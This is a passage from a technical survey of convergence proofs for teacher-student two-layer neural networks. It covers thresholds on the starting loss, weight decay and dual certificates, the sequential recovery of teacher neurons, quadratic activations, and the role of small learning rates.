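The teachers must be Δ-separated, which means that the lines through any two of them form an angle of at least Δ. Let v_min and v_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest teacher. Up to constant factors, the theorem reads

```
starting loss:   at most  L0 = Δ³⁶ v_min⁸⁰ / ( k¹⁶² v_max⁷⁸ )
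learning rate:   η at most  1/(k v_max)
conclusion:      loss at most ε after  k v_max/(η ε)  steps
```

Neither the threshold nor the speed depends on the number of students. The theorem holds for any arrangement of the students, as long as the loss is low.

For two orthogonal teachers of length 1, the threshold is about 10⁻⁴². This corresponds to a typical output error of about 10⁻²¹, which is smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The theorem's value is therefore in showing that a region of guaranteed convergence exists and does not shrink as the student gets wider. As described earlier, random directions with fitted lengths reach this region if the network is wide enough.

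### A low loss forces a student close to every teacher

The proof first shows that no teacher can be without a nearby student when the loss is low. It does this with a test function, which responds strongly to one teacher and hardly at all to neurons in other directions. For a teacher v of length 1 and a small width τ, the test function is

```
h(x)  =  |v·x| − c    if |v·x| ≤ τ
h(x)  =  0            otherwise
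```

where c, about τ/2, is the average of |v·x| over the slab |v·x| ≤ τ. This slab surrounds the teacher's kink, the plane on which |v·x| changes slope.

We measure how strongly h responds to a neuron by averaging the product of h and the neuron's output over the inputs. For the teacher itself, both h and the variation of |v·x| are of order τ on the slab, and an input falls in the slab with probability of order τ, so the average is of order τ³.

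Another neuron |w·x|, at angle φ to the teacher, is linear along most lines that cross the slab in the direction of v. It contributes nothing there, because h is symmetric about the kink and averages to zero. The neuron contributes only where its own kink crosses the slab, which happens on a fraction τ/φ of it, so the response is only of order τ⁴/φ.

Suppose that every student is at least an angle δ from this teacher. The total contribution of all students is at most of order k when the loss is low and the teachers have length 1, so together the other neurons produce a response of at most order kτ⁴/δ. If τ is a small multiple of δ/k, the teacher's τ³ is larger. The error R = f − f* must then have a response of order τ³ in size, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a lower bound on the loss:

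```
L  ≥  order (τ³)² / E h²  =  order τ⁶/τ³  =  order (δ/k)³
```

At loss L, every teacher therefore has a student within an angle of order k L^(1/3). Zhou and colleagues also show that the students within this angle contribute at least half of the teacher's length. The power 1/3 cannot be improved, because the pair in the example has a loss of order δ³ and no student closer than δ.

A second test function, built from high-degree polynomials, handles students that are far from all teachers. It gives an upper bound of order √L on the sum of ‖w_j‖²δ_j² over all students, where δ_j is the angle between student j and its nearest teacher. When L is small, a student at a large angle to every teacher must therefore have a small norm.

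### The average neuron

One student per teacher is not enough for the proof, because the students sharing a teacher also have to add up to roughly the right vector. Assign each student to the nearest teacher, and flip its sign if necessary so that it points to the same side, which does not change |w_j·x|. Define

```
p_l  =  Σ_{j in group l} ‖w_j‖ w_j          e_l  =  p_l − v_l
```

Zhou and colleagues call p_l the average neuron, although it is a sum. It is what the group would amount to if all its students merged into one, and e_l is the remaining error of that merged student. The network's error then splits into R = R_1 + R_2, where

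```
R_1(x)  =  Σ_l (e_l·x) sign(v_l·x)
R_2(x)  =  Σ_l Σ_{j in group l} ‖w_j‖ (w_j·x) ( sign(w_j·x) − sign(v_l·x) )
```

R_1 contains only the merged students, so it behaves as it would if the student network had exactly as many neurons as the teacher. Its mean square is at least of order (Δ³/k³) Σ‖e_l‖², which is quadratic in the errors e_l. The proof compares R_1 at equally spaced points across a teacher's kink, much like Tian's argument about small gradients. R_2 is non-zero only on inputs where a student and its teacher have opposite signs. In the two-student example, R_1 is zero and R_2 is the whole error. For one misaligned student of the right length, the δ² term comes from R_1.

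For teachers of bounded length, the bound on far students limits the mean square of R_2 to order k^(5/2) L^(3/4). Since R_1 = R − R_2, the mean square of R_1 is also small, so every ‖e_l‖ is at most of order L^(3/8), up to a factor that depends on k and Δ. The students assigned to a teacher therefore sum to nearly the teacher's vector, even if they point in somewhat different directions.

### A direction in which the loss falls

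The proof must still show that the gradient cannot be too small. It picks a target for every student. A student close to its teacher v_l gets the target q_j v_l, where the shares q_j are non-negative and satisfy Σ q_j‖w_j‖ = 1 in each group. All other students get the target zero. If moving towards these targets lowers the loss at some rate, the gradient's norm is at least that rate divided by the distance to the targets.

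After a correction for the fan-out weights, which change with the students' lengths, the rate is

```
2L  +  E [ R(x) G(x) ]

G(x)  =  Σ_l Σ_j q_j ‖w_j‖ (v_l·x) ( sign(v_l·x) − sign(w_j·x) )
```

The second term could be negative and cancel the first, so the proof uses the split of R. Every summand of G and of R_2 is zero where the signs agree and positive where they differ. The product R_2·G is therefore never negative, so it cannot cancel the first term. This happens in the two-student example, where the output is too high near the boundary and turning the students towards the teacher lowers it.

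R_1 can have either sign, but it is small. Its product with G averages at least −C·max‖e_l‖·δ_max², where δ_max is the angle from the first test function and C depends on the teachers. With the two earlier bounds, this is of order

```
L^(3/8) · ( L^(1/3) )²  =  L^(25/24)
```

When L is small, L^(25/24) is less than L, but only by a factor of L^(1/24). That factor only reaches 0.1 when the loss is down to 10⁻²⁴. This narrow margin produces the huge exponents in L0, because solving for L raises everything else to the 24th power. For example, the factor Δ^(−3/2) in front of L^(25/24) in the proof becomes Δ³⁶ in the threshold. A slightly better exponent in any of the earlier bounds would enlarge the region considerably.

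Below the threshold, moving towards the targets therefore lowers the loss at a rate of at least L. The distance to the targets is at most of order √(k v_max), which gives

```
‖∇L‖  ≥  κ L,        κ of order 1/√(k v_max)
```

The gradient can vanish only if the loss is zero, so there are no spurious local minima or saddles in this region.

### From the gradient bound to a rate

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient:

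```
dL/dt  =  −‖∇L‖²  ≤  −κ² L²

so   d(1/L)/dt ≥ κ²     and     L(t)  ≤  1/(κ² t)
```

For gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues show that one step lowers the loss by at least ηκ²L²/4, so the loss after T steps is at most 4/(κ²ηT). They also cover stochastic gradient descent with a fresh batch at every step. The required batch size is polynomial, growing like d² and 1/ε³ for a target loss ε.

The exponent in the gradient bound determines the rate. If the gradient is at least of order L^a with a above 1/2, the same calculation gives a loss of order t^(−1/(2a−1)).

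| Gradient at least of order | Loss falls like | Time to divide the loss by 1,000, late in training | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L^(1/2) | e^(−ct) | A fixed amount | Exact width, orthonormal teachers |
| L^(2/3) | t⁻³ | 10 times as long as so far | One teacher, Xu and Du |
| L | t⁻¹ | 1,000 times as long as so far | Δ-separated teachers, Zhou and colleagues |

The last two rows differ because they use different targets. Under Zhou and colleagues' choice, students can be a fixed distance from their targets even when the loss is tiny, because the shares q_j need not match the students' current contributions. For one teacher, Xu and Du base each student's target on its current share, so the distance shrinks with the loss.

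The pair's gradient is of order δ² and its loss is of order δ³, so the exponent 2/3 in L^(2/3) is the best possible. In the modified network, the pair's angle satisfies dδ/dt ≈ −2δ²/π, and the loss again falls like t⁻³, faster than the 1/t bound guarantees.

### Students that cancel each other

All of this relies on non-negative fan-out weights. Suppose a network has recovered every teacher exactly, and we add two students with the same weight vector w and fan-out weights a and −a. Their outputs cancel on every input, so the loss and its gradient are still zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves both students where they are, whatever the direction of w and however large a is.

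Such pairs break the proof in two places. The test-function argument needs a limit on the students' total contribution. When all fan-out weights are non-negative, a low loss limits this total, because the contributions can't cancel and a large total would make the output too large. With cancelling pairs, the total can be arbitrarily large even at zero loss. The descent argument also needs R_2 to be non-negative, but a student with a negative fan-out weight contributes negatively to it.

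In *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge allow both signs in the teacher and the student and return to ordinary ReLUs. The student network also has a trainable constant and a trainable linear term, and the labels have their mean and their linear part removed in advance. To deal with cancellation, they add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights:

```
L_λ  =  E ( f(x) − y )²  +  (λ/2) Σ_i ( a_i² + ‖w_i‖² )
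```

where y is the label after this preprocessing.

### What weight decay does

When the rest of the network is correct, only the penalty changes the weights of a cancelling pair with |a_i| = ‖w_i‖. It shrinks both neurons' contributions in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the pair gradually disappears.

Weight decay also removes cancellation between students that share a teacher. Suppose the teacher has strength 1, and two students point along it with contributions of 1.5 and −0.5. Their sum is correct, but the penalty is λ(1.5 + 0.5) = 2λ, twice that of a single student of strength 1. Weight decay pulls both contributions towards zero, while the squared error keeps their sum close to 1. The negative contribution shrinks at a relative rate of 3λ at first, rising to 4λ, and the positive one falls towards 1. With λ = 0.01, the student with the wrong sign loses half of its contribution in about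 20 units of time.

Far students need a further argument, because a signed network could use large contributions that cancel only approximately. Zhou and Ge construct a function C(u) of the student's direction u, called a dual certificate. At each teacher it equals the sign of that teacher's fan-out weight, +1 or −1. In every other direction,

```
|C(u)|  ≤  1 − c δ²
```

where δ is the angle to the nearest teacher's line and c is a positive constant. They also build C so that one can compute Σ_j s_j C(u_j), with s_j = a_j‖w_j‖, from the network's output alone. If the student network nearly matches the teacher network, this sum nearly equals the teachers' total strength S*, with an error of order √L, where L is the squared error without the penalty. Combining this with the bound on |C| gives

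```
c Σ_j |s_j| δ_j²   ≤   ( Σ_j |s_j| − S* )  +  order √L
```

Without the weight-decay penalty, cancellation could make the bracket arbitrarily large, and the inequality would give no useful bound. At the minimum of L_λ over networks of any width, the bracket is at most zero and √L is of order λ, so the left-hand side is at most of order λ. Students far from every teacher therefore have almost no strength, and as λ goes to zero, only students on the teachers' lines remain.

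Zhou and Ge measure angles up to sign, so their result recovers the line each teacher neuron lies along, but not which way it points. A student pointing along −v can replace one pointing along v if the trainable linear term makes up the difference.

### The algorithm and its width condition

The theorem assumes that the teachers are Δ-separated and span a subspace of dimension r, much smaller than d. A further condition concerns the matrix

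```
H  =  Σ_l a°_l v_l v_lᵀ
```

where a°_l is teacher l's fan-out weight. H must have rank r, so that the quadratic part of the labels reveals the whole subspace. Separation alone does not guarantee this. Four teachers in the plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, with fan-out weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, give H = 0.

Training has three stages:

1. One gradient step with learning rate and weight decay both equal to 1. The weight decay erases the starting weights, and each student's new weight vector is approximately proportional to H w_i, which lies in the teachers' subspace.
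2. A convex fit of the fan-out weights with the directions held fixed and a penalty on Σ|a_i|‖w_i‖. Afterwards, the algorithm rescales each student so that |a_i| = ‖w_i‖.
3. Gradient descent on both layers in several rounds, with λ halved after each round.

The width condition comes from stage 1, which must end with at least one student within some angle ε_0 of each teacher. This takes on the order of (1/ε_0)^O(r) students, where ε_0 depends only on the teacher network and not on the final error ε. Stage 3 alone requires only m ≥ k and a good starting point.

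In stage 3, progress depends on the gap ζ between the current L_λ and the lowest value that a network of any width could reach. Up to factors that depend on the teachers,

```
‖∇L_λ‖²  ≥  ζ⁴/λ²        for  λ² ≤ ζ ≤ λ^(9/5)
```

Ignoring those factors, the permitted range at λ = 0.01 is only 0.0001 to 0.00025. Each round starts inside the range and reduces the gap to order λ². Halving λ then lowers the range so that the next round can begin. By the bound above, a round takes time of order λ²/ζ³, which is 1/λ⁴ when ζ reaches λ². The remaining squared error is of order λ², so reaching an error of ε takes time of order 1/ε², which is slower than the 1/ε in the theorem for non-negative fan-out weights.

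The learning rate must also be at most of order λ¹²/d³. With λ of order √ε in the last round, the bound on the number of steps is of order d³/ε⁸. This bound is polynomial, but far too large to predict training time in practice.

### Features learned late in training

Much of the earlier theory of feature learning concerns the start of training. In the works that Zhou and Ge compare with theirs, the first layer takes one or a few gradient steps, finds the teachers' subspace, and then stays fixed while the second layer trains. Zhou and Ge's analysis of stage 3 shows that the final phase can learn the individual teachers' lines rather than only their subspace.

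In the two-student example, if the nearest students are 5 degrees on either side of a teacher and their directions are fixed, adjusting the fan-out weights cannot bring the loss much below 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing it further requires adding students or, as in stage 3, turning the existing ones.

Stage 1 already places a student near every teacher, so the late phase refines roughly correct directions and removes unneeded students. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training reaches the late phase, because the convex fit in stage 2 replaces the middle of training. According to Zhou and Ge, convergence when both layers are trained throughout is an open problem.

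## Networks in which the teachers are recovered one after another

For certain activations other than the ReLU, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that training both layers together from a random start recovers many teachers. The number of students only has to be of order k log k. The networks are

```
student:   f(x)  = Σ_i ‖w_i‖² σ( w_i·x / ‖w_i‖ )
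teacher:   f*(x) = Σ_l a°_l σ( v_l·x )
```

The teachers v_l are orthonormal, and the squares of their positive fan-out weights a°_l add up to 1. A student's length sets its fan-out weight, so a single student w_i recovers v_l when w_i is a multiple of v_l and ‖w_i‖² = a°_l. Each training step uses one new Gaussian input. The proof requires the activation σ to be even, so that σ(−z) = σ(z), and to have no quadratic part in the following sense.

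### How strongly nearly perpendicular neurons interact

The Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2, … are polynomials of increasing degree that have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. After the constant, the first two are z and (z² − 1)/√2. Any activation with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of them, σ = Σ b_j h_j, called its Hermite expansion. For two unit vectors u and v whose angle has cosine c,

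```
E σ(u·x) σ(v·x)  =  Σ_j b_j² c^j
```

The information exponent is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which b_j is not zero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for the absolute value and 4 for h_4. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, Ren and Lee (2024) credit the concept to a 2021 paper by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath.

A teacher's pull on a student is proportional to the derivative of this sum, Σ j b_j² c^(j−1). For the ReLU, the j = 1 term is the constant pull of 1/4 described earlier. For h_4, the pull is 4c³. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random student and a teacher is typically about 0.03, so the h_4 pull is about 0.003% of its strength at zero angle. An even activation with an exponent above 2 therefore makes nearly perpendicular neurons almost independent, without needing thresholds that keep the neurons inactive on most inputs.

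### Slow growth, then a sudden turn

A weak pull also means that a student's own teacher hardly moves it at first. Let q_l be the squared cosine between a student and teacher v_l. For h_4, while all students are short, gradient flow gives

```
dq_l/dt  =  8 q_l ( a°_l q_l  −  Σ_j a°_j q_j² )
```

At a random start every q_l is around 1/d. The sum contains squares of these small numbers, so it is negligible if there are far fewer teachers than dimensions. What remains involves only one teacher:

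```
dq/dt  =  8 a° q²,     so     q(t)  =  1 / ( 1/q(0) − 8 a° t )
```

This expression becomes infinite at T = 1/(8 a° q(0)). The approximation fails shortly before then, but T is a good estimate of when the student aligns with the teacher. Nearly all of the alignment happens in the last tenth of this time. After the first 90%, q is only ten times its starting value, which in 1,000 dimensions might mean 0.01 instead of 0.001.

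Doubling the teacher's fan-out weight halves the recovery time, and so does doubling the starting value of q. For an activation with exponent 2I, the general formula is

```
T  =  1 / ( 4I(I − 1) b² a° q(0)^(I−1) )
```

where b is the coefficient of h_2I. A higher exponent makes the wait longer and the starting value more important.

The student's length does not appear in the equation for q, because a shorter student also has a smaller fan-out weight and so receives a weaker gradient. Small initialisation therefore only keeps the students from interfering with one another here, whereas for ReLU students with fixed fan-out weights it also speeds up turning. For one teacher and a short student at angle θ to it, the equations for h_4 also imply that ‖w‖² sin θ stays constant. A student that starts almost perpendicular to the teacher therefore turns before it does most of its growing, and is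 within 0.6 degrees of the teacher by the time ‖w‖² has grown a hundredfold.

### How a small lead becomes a different outcome

Take two teachers with fan-out weight 1 in 1,000 dimensions and two students, A and B, that start with length 0.01. Their squared cosines with the teachers are

| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Student B | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Both students start closer to teacher 1 than to teacher 2. The formula gives a recovery time for teacher 1 of 1/(8 · 0.006) = 20.8 for A and 1/(8 · 0.005) = 25 for B. The ratio of the two times, 1.2, is the ratio of the starting values. Solving the equation for each student without the approximation gives these angles to teacher 1:

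| Time | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6° | 85.9° |
| 10 | 83.9° | 84.8° |
| 20 | 71° | 81° |
| 22 | 4° | 79° |

Student A's lead has grown from 0.3 degrees to 75 degrees. A then grows, and by time 23.7 it contributes half of what is needed to match teacher 1. From then on A largely cancels that teacher's pull on B, just as a matched student does in Theorem 4. Student B gets no closer to teacher 1 than about 74 degrees. Its squared cosine with teacher 2 has been growing all along, and at about time 32 B turns toward teacher 2. Without A, B would have recovered teacher 1.

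Ren and colleagues compare this to deflation, a method for decomposing tensors that finds one component, subtracts it and looks for the next. Gradient descent needs no separate subtraction step, because the squared error measures only what the students have not yet matched.

The example also shows that the starting length can be too small for a given dimension. With a length of 0.0001, A would reach half of its final contribution at about time 26. By then B would be within 11 degrees of teacher 1 and would have to turn back to reach teacher 2. This problem disappears in high dimensions because the gap between two recovery times increases almost in proportion to d, while the time a student needs to grow increases only logarithmically as its starting length shrinks.

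### Which student recovers which teacher

The starting weights determine which student neuron matches each teacher neuron. For h_4, one can compute the matching by picking the student–teacher pair with the largest a°_l q_l, setting both neurons aside, and repeating the search among the rest. Ren and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training produces the same matching.

Surplus students help because the best students for a later teacher may already be matched to earlier ones. With equal numbers of students and teachers, the last teacher must be matched to the only remaining student, whatever the angle between them. For a random pair, the squared cosine is below 0.01/d about 8% of the time, and recovery then takes at least 100 times as long as it would from 1/d. The proof avoids this problem by considering the log(k/δ) best students for each teacher, where δ is the allowed probability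 of failure. If m is at least 4k log(k/δ), at least one of these students is very likely to be unmatched when that teacher's turn comes.

That student only needs a squared cosine of about (log k)/d, so the required width does not grow exponentially with d.

### The theorem and its price

Write A for the sum of the teachers' fan-out weights, a_min for the smallest of them, and ε for the allowed value of 1 − q at the end. To recover all k teachers, the main conditions are, up to constant factors,

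```
width:            m  ≥  k log(k/δ)
dimension:        d  ≥  A⁴ (log d)^(8I) / ( Δ⁸ a_min⁴ )
starting length:  s  =  d^(−C)
learning rate:    η  ≤  a_min δ / ( A² m k )  ·  min( Δ² / d^I, ε² )

Δ  =  δ / ( m k · max(m, k) )
```

Here C is a large constant, and the bound on η also contains a power of a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, each teacher then has one student that recovers it at almost exactly time T. That student's q is still below 1/√d just before T, but just after T it is above 1 − ε and ‖w‖² is close to a°_l. When the last teacher is recovered, the surplus students still have a squared length below a negative power of d.

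Theorem 5 of *Luck Matters* describes the same outcome, but here training begins from a random start. The guarantee holds only until the last teacher is recovered, and ε cannot be arbitrarily small, so it doesn't guarantee that the loss goes to zero.

The number of steps, which is also the number of samples, is of order d^(2I−1)/a_min² times a polynomial in k. For h_4, the factor d^(2I−1) is d³, which is a billion in 1,000 dimensions. Learning a single teacher with this method takes the same power of d.

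The condition on the dimension is far more restrictive. With equal fan-out weights and m of order k log k, it requires d to be at least of order k^28, ignoring logarithms. Even for two teachers, k^28 is about 270 million. The requirement is this large because the proof must allow for the smallest lead one student might have over another. With 20 teachers, 480 students and a 5% chance of failure, the proof guarantees the leading student a relative lead of only about 3 parts in a billion, and every approximation has to be more accurate than that. In the example above, a lead of 20% was enough in 1,000 dimensions.

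The order k log k also describes only how the width grows with the number of teachers k, not how large it must be for a small network. For 20 teachers and a 5% chance of failure, the bound 4k log(k/δ) gives the 480 students just mentioned, but a technical condition in the same lemma raises the required number to about 118 million.

Earlier work on ordinary training had similar dynamics, but according to Ren and colleagues, the resources required in those analyses grew exponentially with the ratio of the largest to the smallest fan-out weight. Their analysis avoids this growth, so they can study teachers of very different strengths.

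### Many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

Each recovery makes the loss fall abruptly by about a°_l²/2. Suppose that the fan-out weights follow a power law, with a°_l proportional to l^(−β) and β above 1/2. Teacher l is then recovered at a time proportional to l^β, up to logarithmic factors, and the steps add up to

```
L(t)  ~  t^(−(2β−1)/β)  +  m^(−(2β−1))
```

The second term is the loss from teachers that a student network of width m cannot represent. When m is smaller than k, the network recovers roughly the m strongest teachers, up to a logarithmic factor. For β = 0.8, the loss falls like t^(−0.75) until it reaches a floor of order m^(−0.6).

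Ren and colleagues compared this prediction with gradient descent on the population loss, using h_4, 1,024 teachers and 2,048 dimensions. With the best width for each amount of computation, the loss should fall like the computation to the power −1/3. The measured slope was slightly steeper.

### Quadratic activations recover only a subspace

The proof depends on an exponent above 2. For h_2, the corresponding equation for a short student is

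```
dq_l/dt  =  4 q_l ( a°_l  −  Σ_j a°_j q_j )
```

If two teachers have equal fan-out weights, the ratio of their q values never changes. A ratio that starts at 1.2 stays at exactly 1.2 as the student rotates into the teachers' span. For h_4, the ratio instead grows until one teacher dominates.

More time would not help, because the labels don't contain the missing information. With the activation z² and orthonormal teachers e_1 and e_2, the teacher network computes x_1² + x_2². Two students at 45 degrees to both teachers compute

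```
½ (x_1 + x_2)²  +  ½ (x_1 − x_2)²  =  x_1² + x_2²
```

When the activation is purely quadratic, the loss can be zero even though no student neuron has recovered a teacher, because rotations that mix the students leave the matrix Σ w_i w_iᵀ, and therefore the output, unchanged. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) therefore aims to recover the subspace spanned by the teachers in this case.

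Unequal fan-out weights restore some of the information. For example, the function 2x_1² + x_2² determines the two coordinate axes, because they are the eigenvectors of its matrix. But if the teachers are not orthogonal, the eigenvectors are not the teachers, and no method can recover the teachers from the labels alone.

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* that gradient flow also learns such orthogonal directions one after another. They measure how much of each teacher lies in the subspace spanned by the students, because the direction of a single student is not very informative. Teacher l enters this subspace at a time proportional to (log d)/a°_l. This is much shorter than the time for h_4, which grows almost in proportion to d.

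However, the students cannot be treated separately. With unequal weights, every short student turns towards the strongest teacher, wherever it starts. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore follow a matrix that describes all the students together, and bound it from above and below by matrices that start out diagonal, for which the teachers can be treated separately. With equal fan-out weights, their version of stochastic gradient descent, which keeps the students orthonormal, finds the subspace from about dk samples, up to logarithmic factors.

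### What extra students change in a quadratic network

Extra students do not resolve the ambiguity. They add to it, as Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) show in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. For k orthogonal teachers with equal weights, the zero-loss solutions form a continuous family of dimension

```
mk − k(k + 1)/2
```

With three teachers, the family of zero-loss solutions has 3 dimensions for three students and 12 for six. At each solution, the loss also has no curvature in (d − k)(m − k) further directions, but only when there are more students than teachers (m > k). With a small learning rate, training ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the starting weights, so each student's final position within the teachers' subspace depends on its random start.

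Nor do extra students shorten the initial plateau much. If the learning rate grows in proportion to m, the early drop in loss, relative to its value on the plateau, is proportional to

```
( e^(16t/k) − 1 )  /  ( 1 + 2/k − m/(m + 2) )
```

The number of students affects only the denominator. With three teachers and typical starting cosines of 0.01, the loss falls by 10% by time 1.05 for three students, 1.02 for six and 0.96 for infinitely many.

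These results assume a fresh input at every step, and width can matter more when training uses a fixed sample. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study that case in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, with both widths growing in proportion to d and the number of samples in proportion to d². Using partly non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, they find that gradient flow with weight decay reaches the global minimum once the student's width exceeds a threshold that can be below d. A narrower student can remain at a higher loss. The student recovers the matrix Σ v_l v_lᵀ, not the individual teachers, and the number of samples needed to recover it perfectly depends on both widths.

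### A quadratic part can help if something follows it

A quadratic part prevents recovery of individual teachers only if the activation has no higher-order terms. Ren and Lee study activations that combine h_2 with terms of degree L and above, where L is at least 3. The quadratic part first rotates the students into the teachers' subspace and leaves their small leads almost unchanged. The higher-order terms then amplify these leads inside the subspace, where the squared cosine between a student and a teacher is typically about 1/k instead of 1/d.

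This order greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Without the quadratic part, the standard analysis requires about k d^(L−1) samples, whereas Ren and Lee's requires about d k^(L−1). For L = 4, ten teachers and 1,000 dimensions, that is 10 billion against one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of students is of order k, up to logarithmic factors. However, Ren and Lee's training procedure is less natural than that of Ren and colleagues, because each student in the first layer trains independently of the others and a separate regression sets the fan-out weights afterwards.

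Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) find the same sequence for general activations in a statistical-physics analysis, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. Their student and teacher networks have equal width, which grows in proportion to d. The student network first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target, which determine the teachers only up to a rotation. Individual students begin to match individual teachers later, after on the order of k^r/(log k)^(r−2) steps, where r is the lowest degree above 2 in the activation's Hermite expansion. For the ReLU, which has no cubic term, r is 4.

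## What the small learning rate is for

For the activation h_4, Ren and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of d³ training steps. One factor of d comes from the time a student needs to find its teacher, and the other d² comes from the learning rate η, which must be at most of order 1/d². Most of the convergence proofs set an upper limit on η, but the limits vary widely. Zhou and colleagues allow η of order 1/k for k teachers of length 1, whereas Xu and Du's theorem limits η to about 10^−2595 for two students.

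The limits differ because a small η has several purposes. It keeps gradient descent close to gradient flow, stops the lengths of weight vectors from drifting, prevents very short student weight vectors from taking steps much longer than their own length, and averages out the randomness of sampled inputs.

### Staying close to gradient flow

Many of the proofs bound a derivative, such as how fast an angle shrinks. Each finite step uses only the gradient at its starting point, which adds an error of order η². Halving η quarters the error per step and doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves.

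How small η has to be depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose m students with fan-out weights of 1 all point along a single teacher v. As in phase 2 of the proof by Xu and Du, one step multiplies the remaining error Σ w_j − v by 1 − ηm/2. If η is above 2/m, the sum of the students overshoots the teacher, and if η is above 4/m, the error grows at every step. These limits shrink as m grows because all the students make the same correction, so a step that is harmless for one student can be too large for 20. For 20 students the limits are 0.1 and 0.2.

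Zhou and colleagues' limit on the learning rate does not depend on m because they set each fan-out weight to ‖w_i‖, which makes a student's gradient proportional to its length. When many students fit the same teachers, each student is shorter and moves less. The curvature then depends on the students' total contribution, which is at most of order k v_max when the loss is low.

### Length drift

Theorem 4 of *Luck Matters* assumes that every student keeps length 1. Tian and colleagues justify this by proving that batch normalisation conserves the length, but their proof treats training as continuous. If a unit vector takes a step ηu at right angles to itself, its new length is

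```
√( 1 + η² ‖u‖² )
```

Taking η to be very small makes this growth negligible. We can estimate it for a single student that starts 60 degrees from its teacher. At angle θ, u has length (π − θ) sin θ/(2π), and adding up the growth until the student reaches the teacher gives a final length of about 1 + 0.1η. With η = 0.1, the student ends up about 1% too long.

A student whose length has drifted from 1 no longer exactly cancels its teacher's pull. If two orthonormal teachers have students that are both 1% too long, each student pushes the other slightly harder than its teacher pulls that student, and the students settle about 0.2 degrees from their teachers. Rescaling the students to length 1 after every step removes this error. The drift is less harmful in a batch-normalised network, because the output does not depend on the vector's length and a longer vector only turns more slowly.

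### Steps longer than the student

The gradient of a ReLU student with a fixed fan-out weight does not shrink with the length of its weight vector. Early in training, each step has length of order η‖v‖, even if the weight vector is a thousand times shorter.

If a teacher has length 1 and a single student starts at a right angle to it with length 0.001, gradient flow would at most double the student's component perpendicular to the teacher, to 0.002. Gradient descent with η = 0.05 raises that component to 0.009 in the first step. After five steps the student has length 0.11 and is still 6 degrees from the teacher, compared with about 1 degree under gradient flow. Starting with a shorter student hardly helps, since the first step would still leave it about 32 degrees from the teacher. To benefit from a small initialisation scale s, we therefore need η to be small compared with s.

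In this example the angle still falls at every step, because each step adds a positive multiple of the teacher to a positive multiple of the student. Xu and Du's proof doesn't use this fact and treats the second-order part of each step as if it always turned the student away from the teacher. This part is larger for shorter students, and bounding it requires η to be below s ε₁²/‖v‖ in the turning phase, where ε₁ is the angle the phase must reach.

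*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* avoids the problem by giving each student neuron its own learning rate of at most α‖w_j‖/|a_j|. The gradient with respect to w_j is proportional to |a_j|, so each step changes w_j by at most order α‖w_j‖, which is a small fraction of its length however short it is. The neuron's fan-out weight also changes by only a small fraction per step.

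### Averaging over fresh inputs

Ren and colleagues use one new input per step, so each step has a useful part and a random part. Over T steps, the sum of the useful parts grows in proportion to T, while the random parts partly cancel and their sum grows only like √T. With a smaller learning rate η, the same progress takes more steps and less noise accumulates.

The factor 1/d² for h_4 keeps the noise in the updates smaller than the initial alignment. Each input changes the cosine between student and teacher by a random amount of order η. Alignment takes on the order of d/η steps, so the random changes add up to about η√(d/η) = √(ηd). The starting cosine is only about 1/√d, so the noise stays below it only if η is below about 1/d², which is one millionth in 1,000 dimensions. If the noise must also preserve one student's relative lead of Δ over another, the limit falls to Δ²/d².

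Zhou and colleagues instead reduce the noise by averaging over a large batch at every step. They need a batch size proportional to 1/η, so halving the learning rate doubles both the batch size and the number of steps. We would expect this from a proof that requires every batch to be accurate, since a smaller η means more batches that could be inaccurate.

### The conditions compared

The table gives the limits up to constant factors. In Ren and colleagues' notation, A is the sum of the teachers' fan-out weights, a_min is the smallest of those weights, 2I is the information exponent, δ is the failure probability, and ε is the final alignment error.

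| Proof | Learning rate at most | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1/(k v_max) | Curvature of the loss |
| Xu and Du | s²/(m^169 ‖v‖²) | Short students |
| Zhu and colleagues | A power of m^(−k²) | Short students |
| Ren and colleagues | a_min δ/(A² m k) · min(Δ²/d^I, ε²) | Noise from single inputs |
| *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* | Different for each student, with α below λ²/(8C²) | Steps must stay short relative to the student's weights |

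Zhu and colleagues do not specify the power. Their alignment phase requires η to be well below s ε₁²/‖v‖, much as in Xu and Du, but the alignment argument fails for two or more teachers.

Such a limit can be far below the learning rates used in practice. Xu and Du used η = 0.05 in their simulations. For two students and a teacher of length 1, with all unspecified constants set to 1, their theorem requires s to be at most 10^−1272. Squaring s and dividing by m^169 then limits η to about 10^−2595, which double-precision arithmetic would round to zero. At that learning rate, the turning and growing phases would take roughly 10^2595 steps.

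Almost all of this gap comes from the short students. Once the students have grown, phase 3 only requires η to be of order 1/m², or 1/4 here, so training could switch to a much larger rate. The proof could also avoid the square of s, which appears because it uses the starting length as a lower bound throughout phase 2, although the students have grown considerably by the end of phase 1. If it used their length at the end of phase 1 instead, phase 1 would set the limit on η, at about 10^−1323. This is still extremely small, but the change suggests that the exponent reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of gradient descent.

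### Noisy labels

All these proofs assume exact labels. Once the student network has recovered the teacher, its error is zero on every input, so the sampling noise disappears even at a fixed learning rate. With noisy labels and a fixed learning rate, the error in each new label would keep moving the weights.

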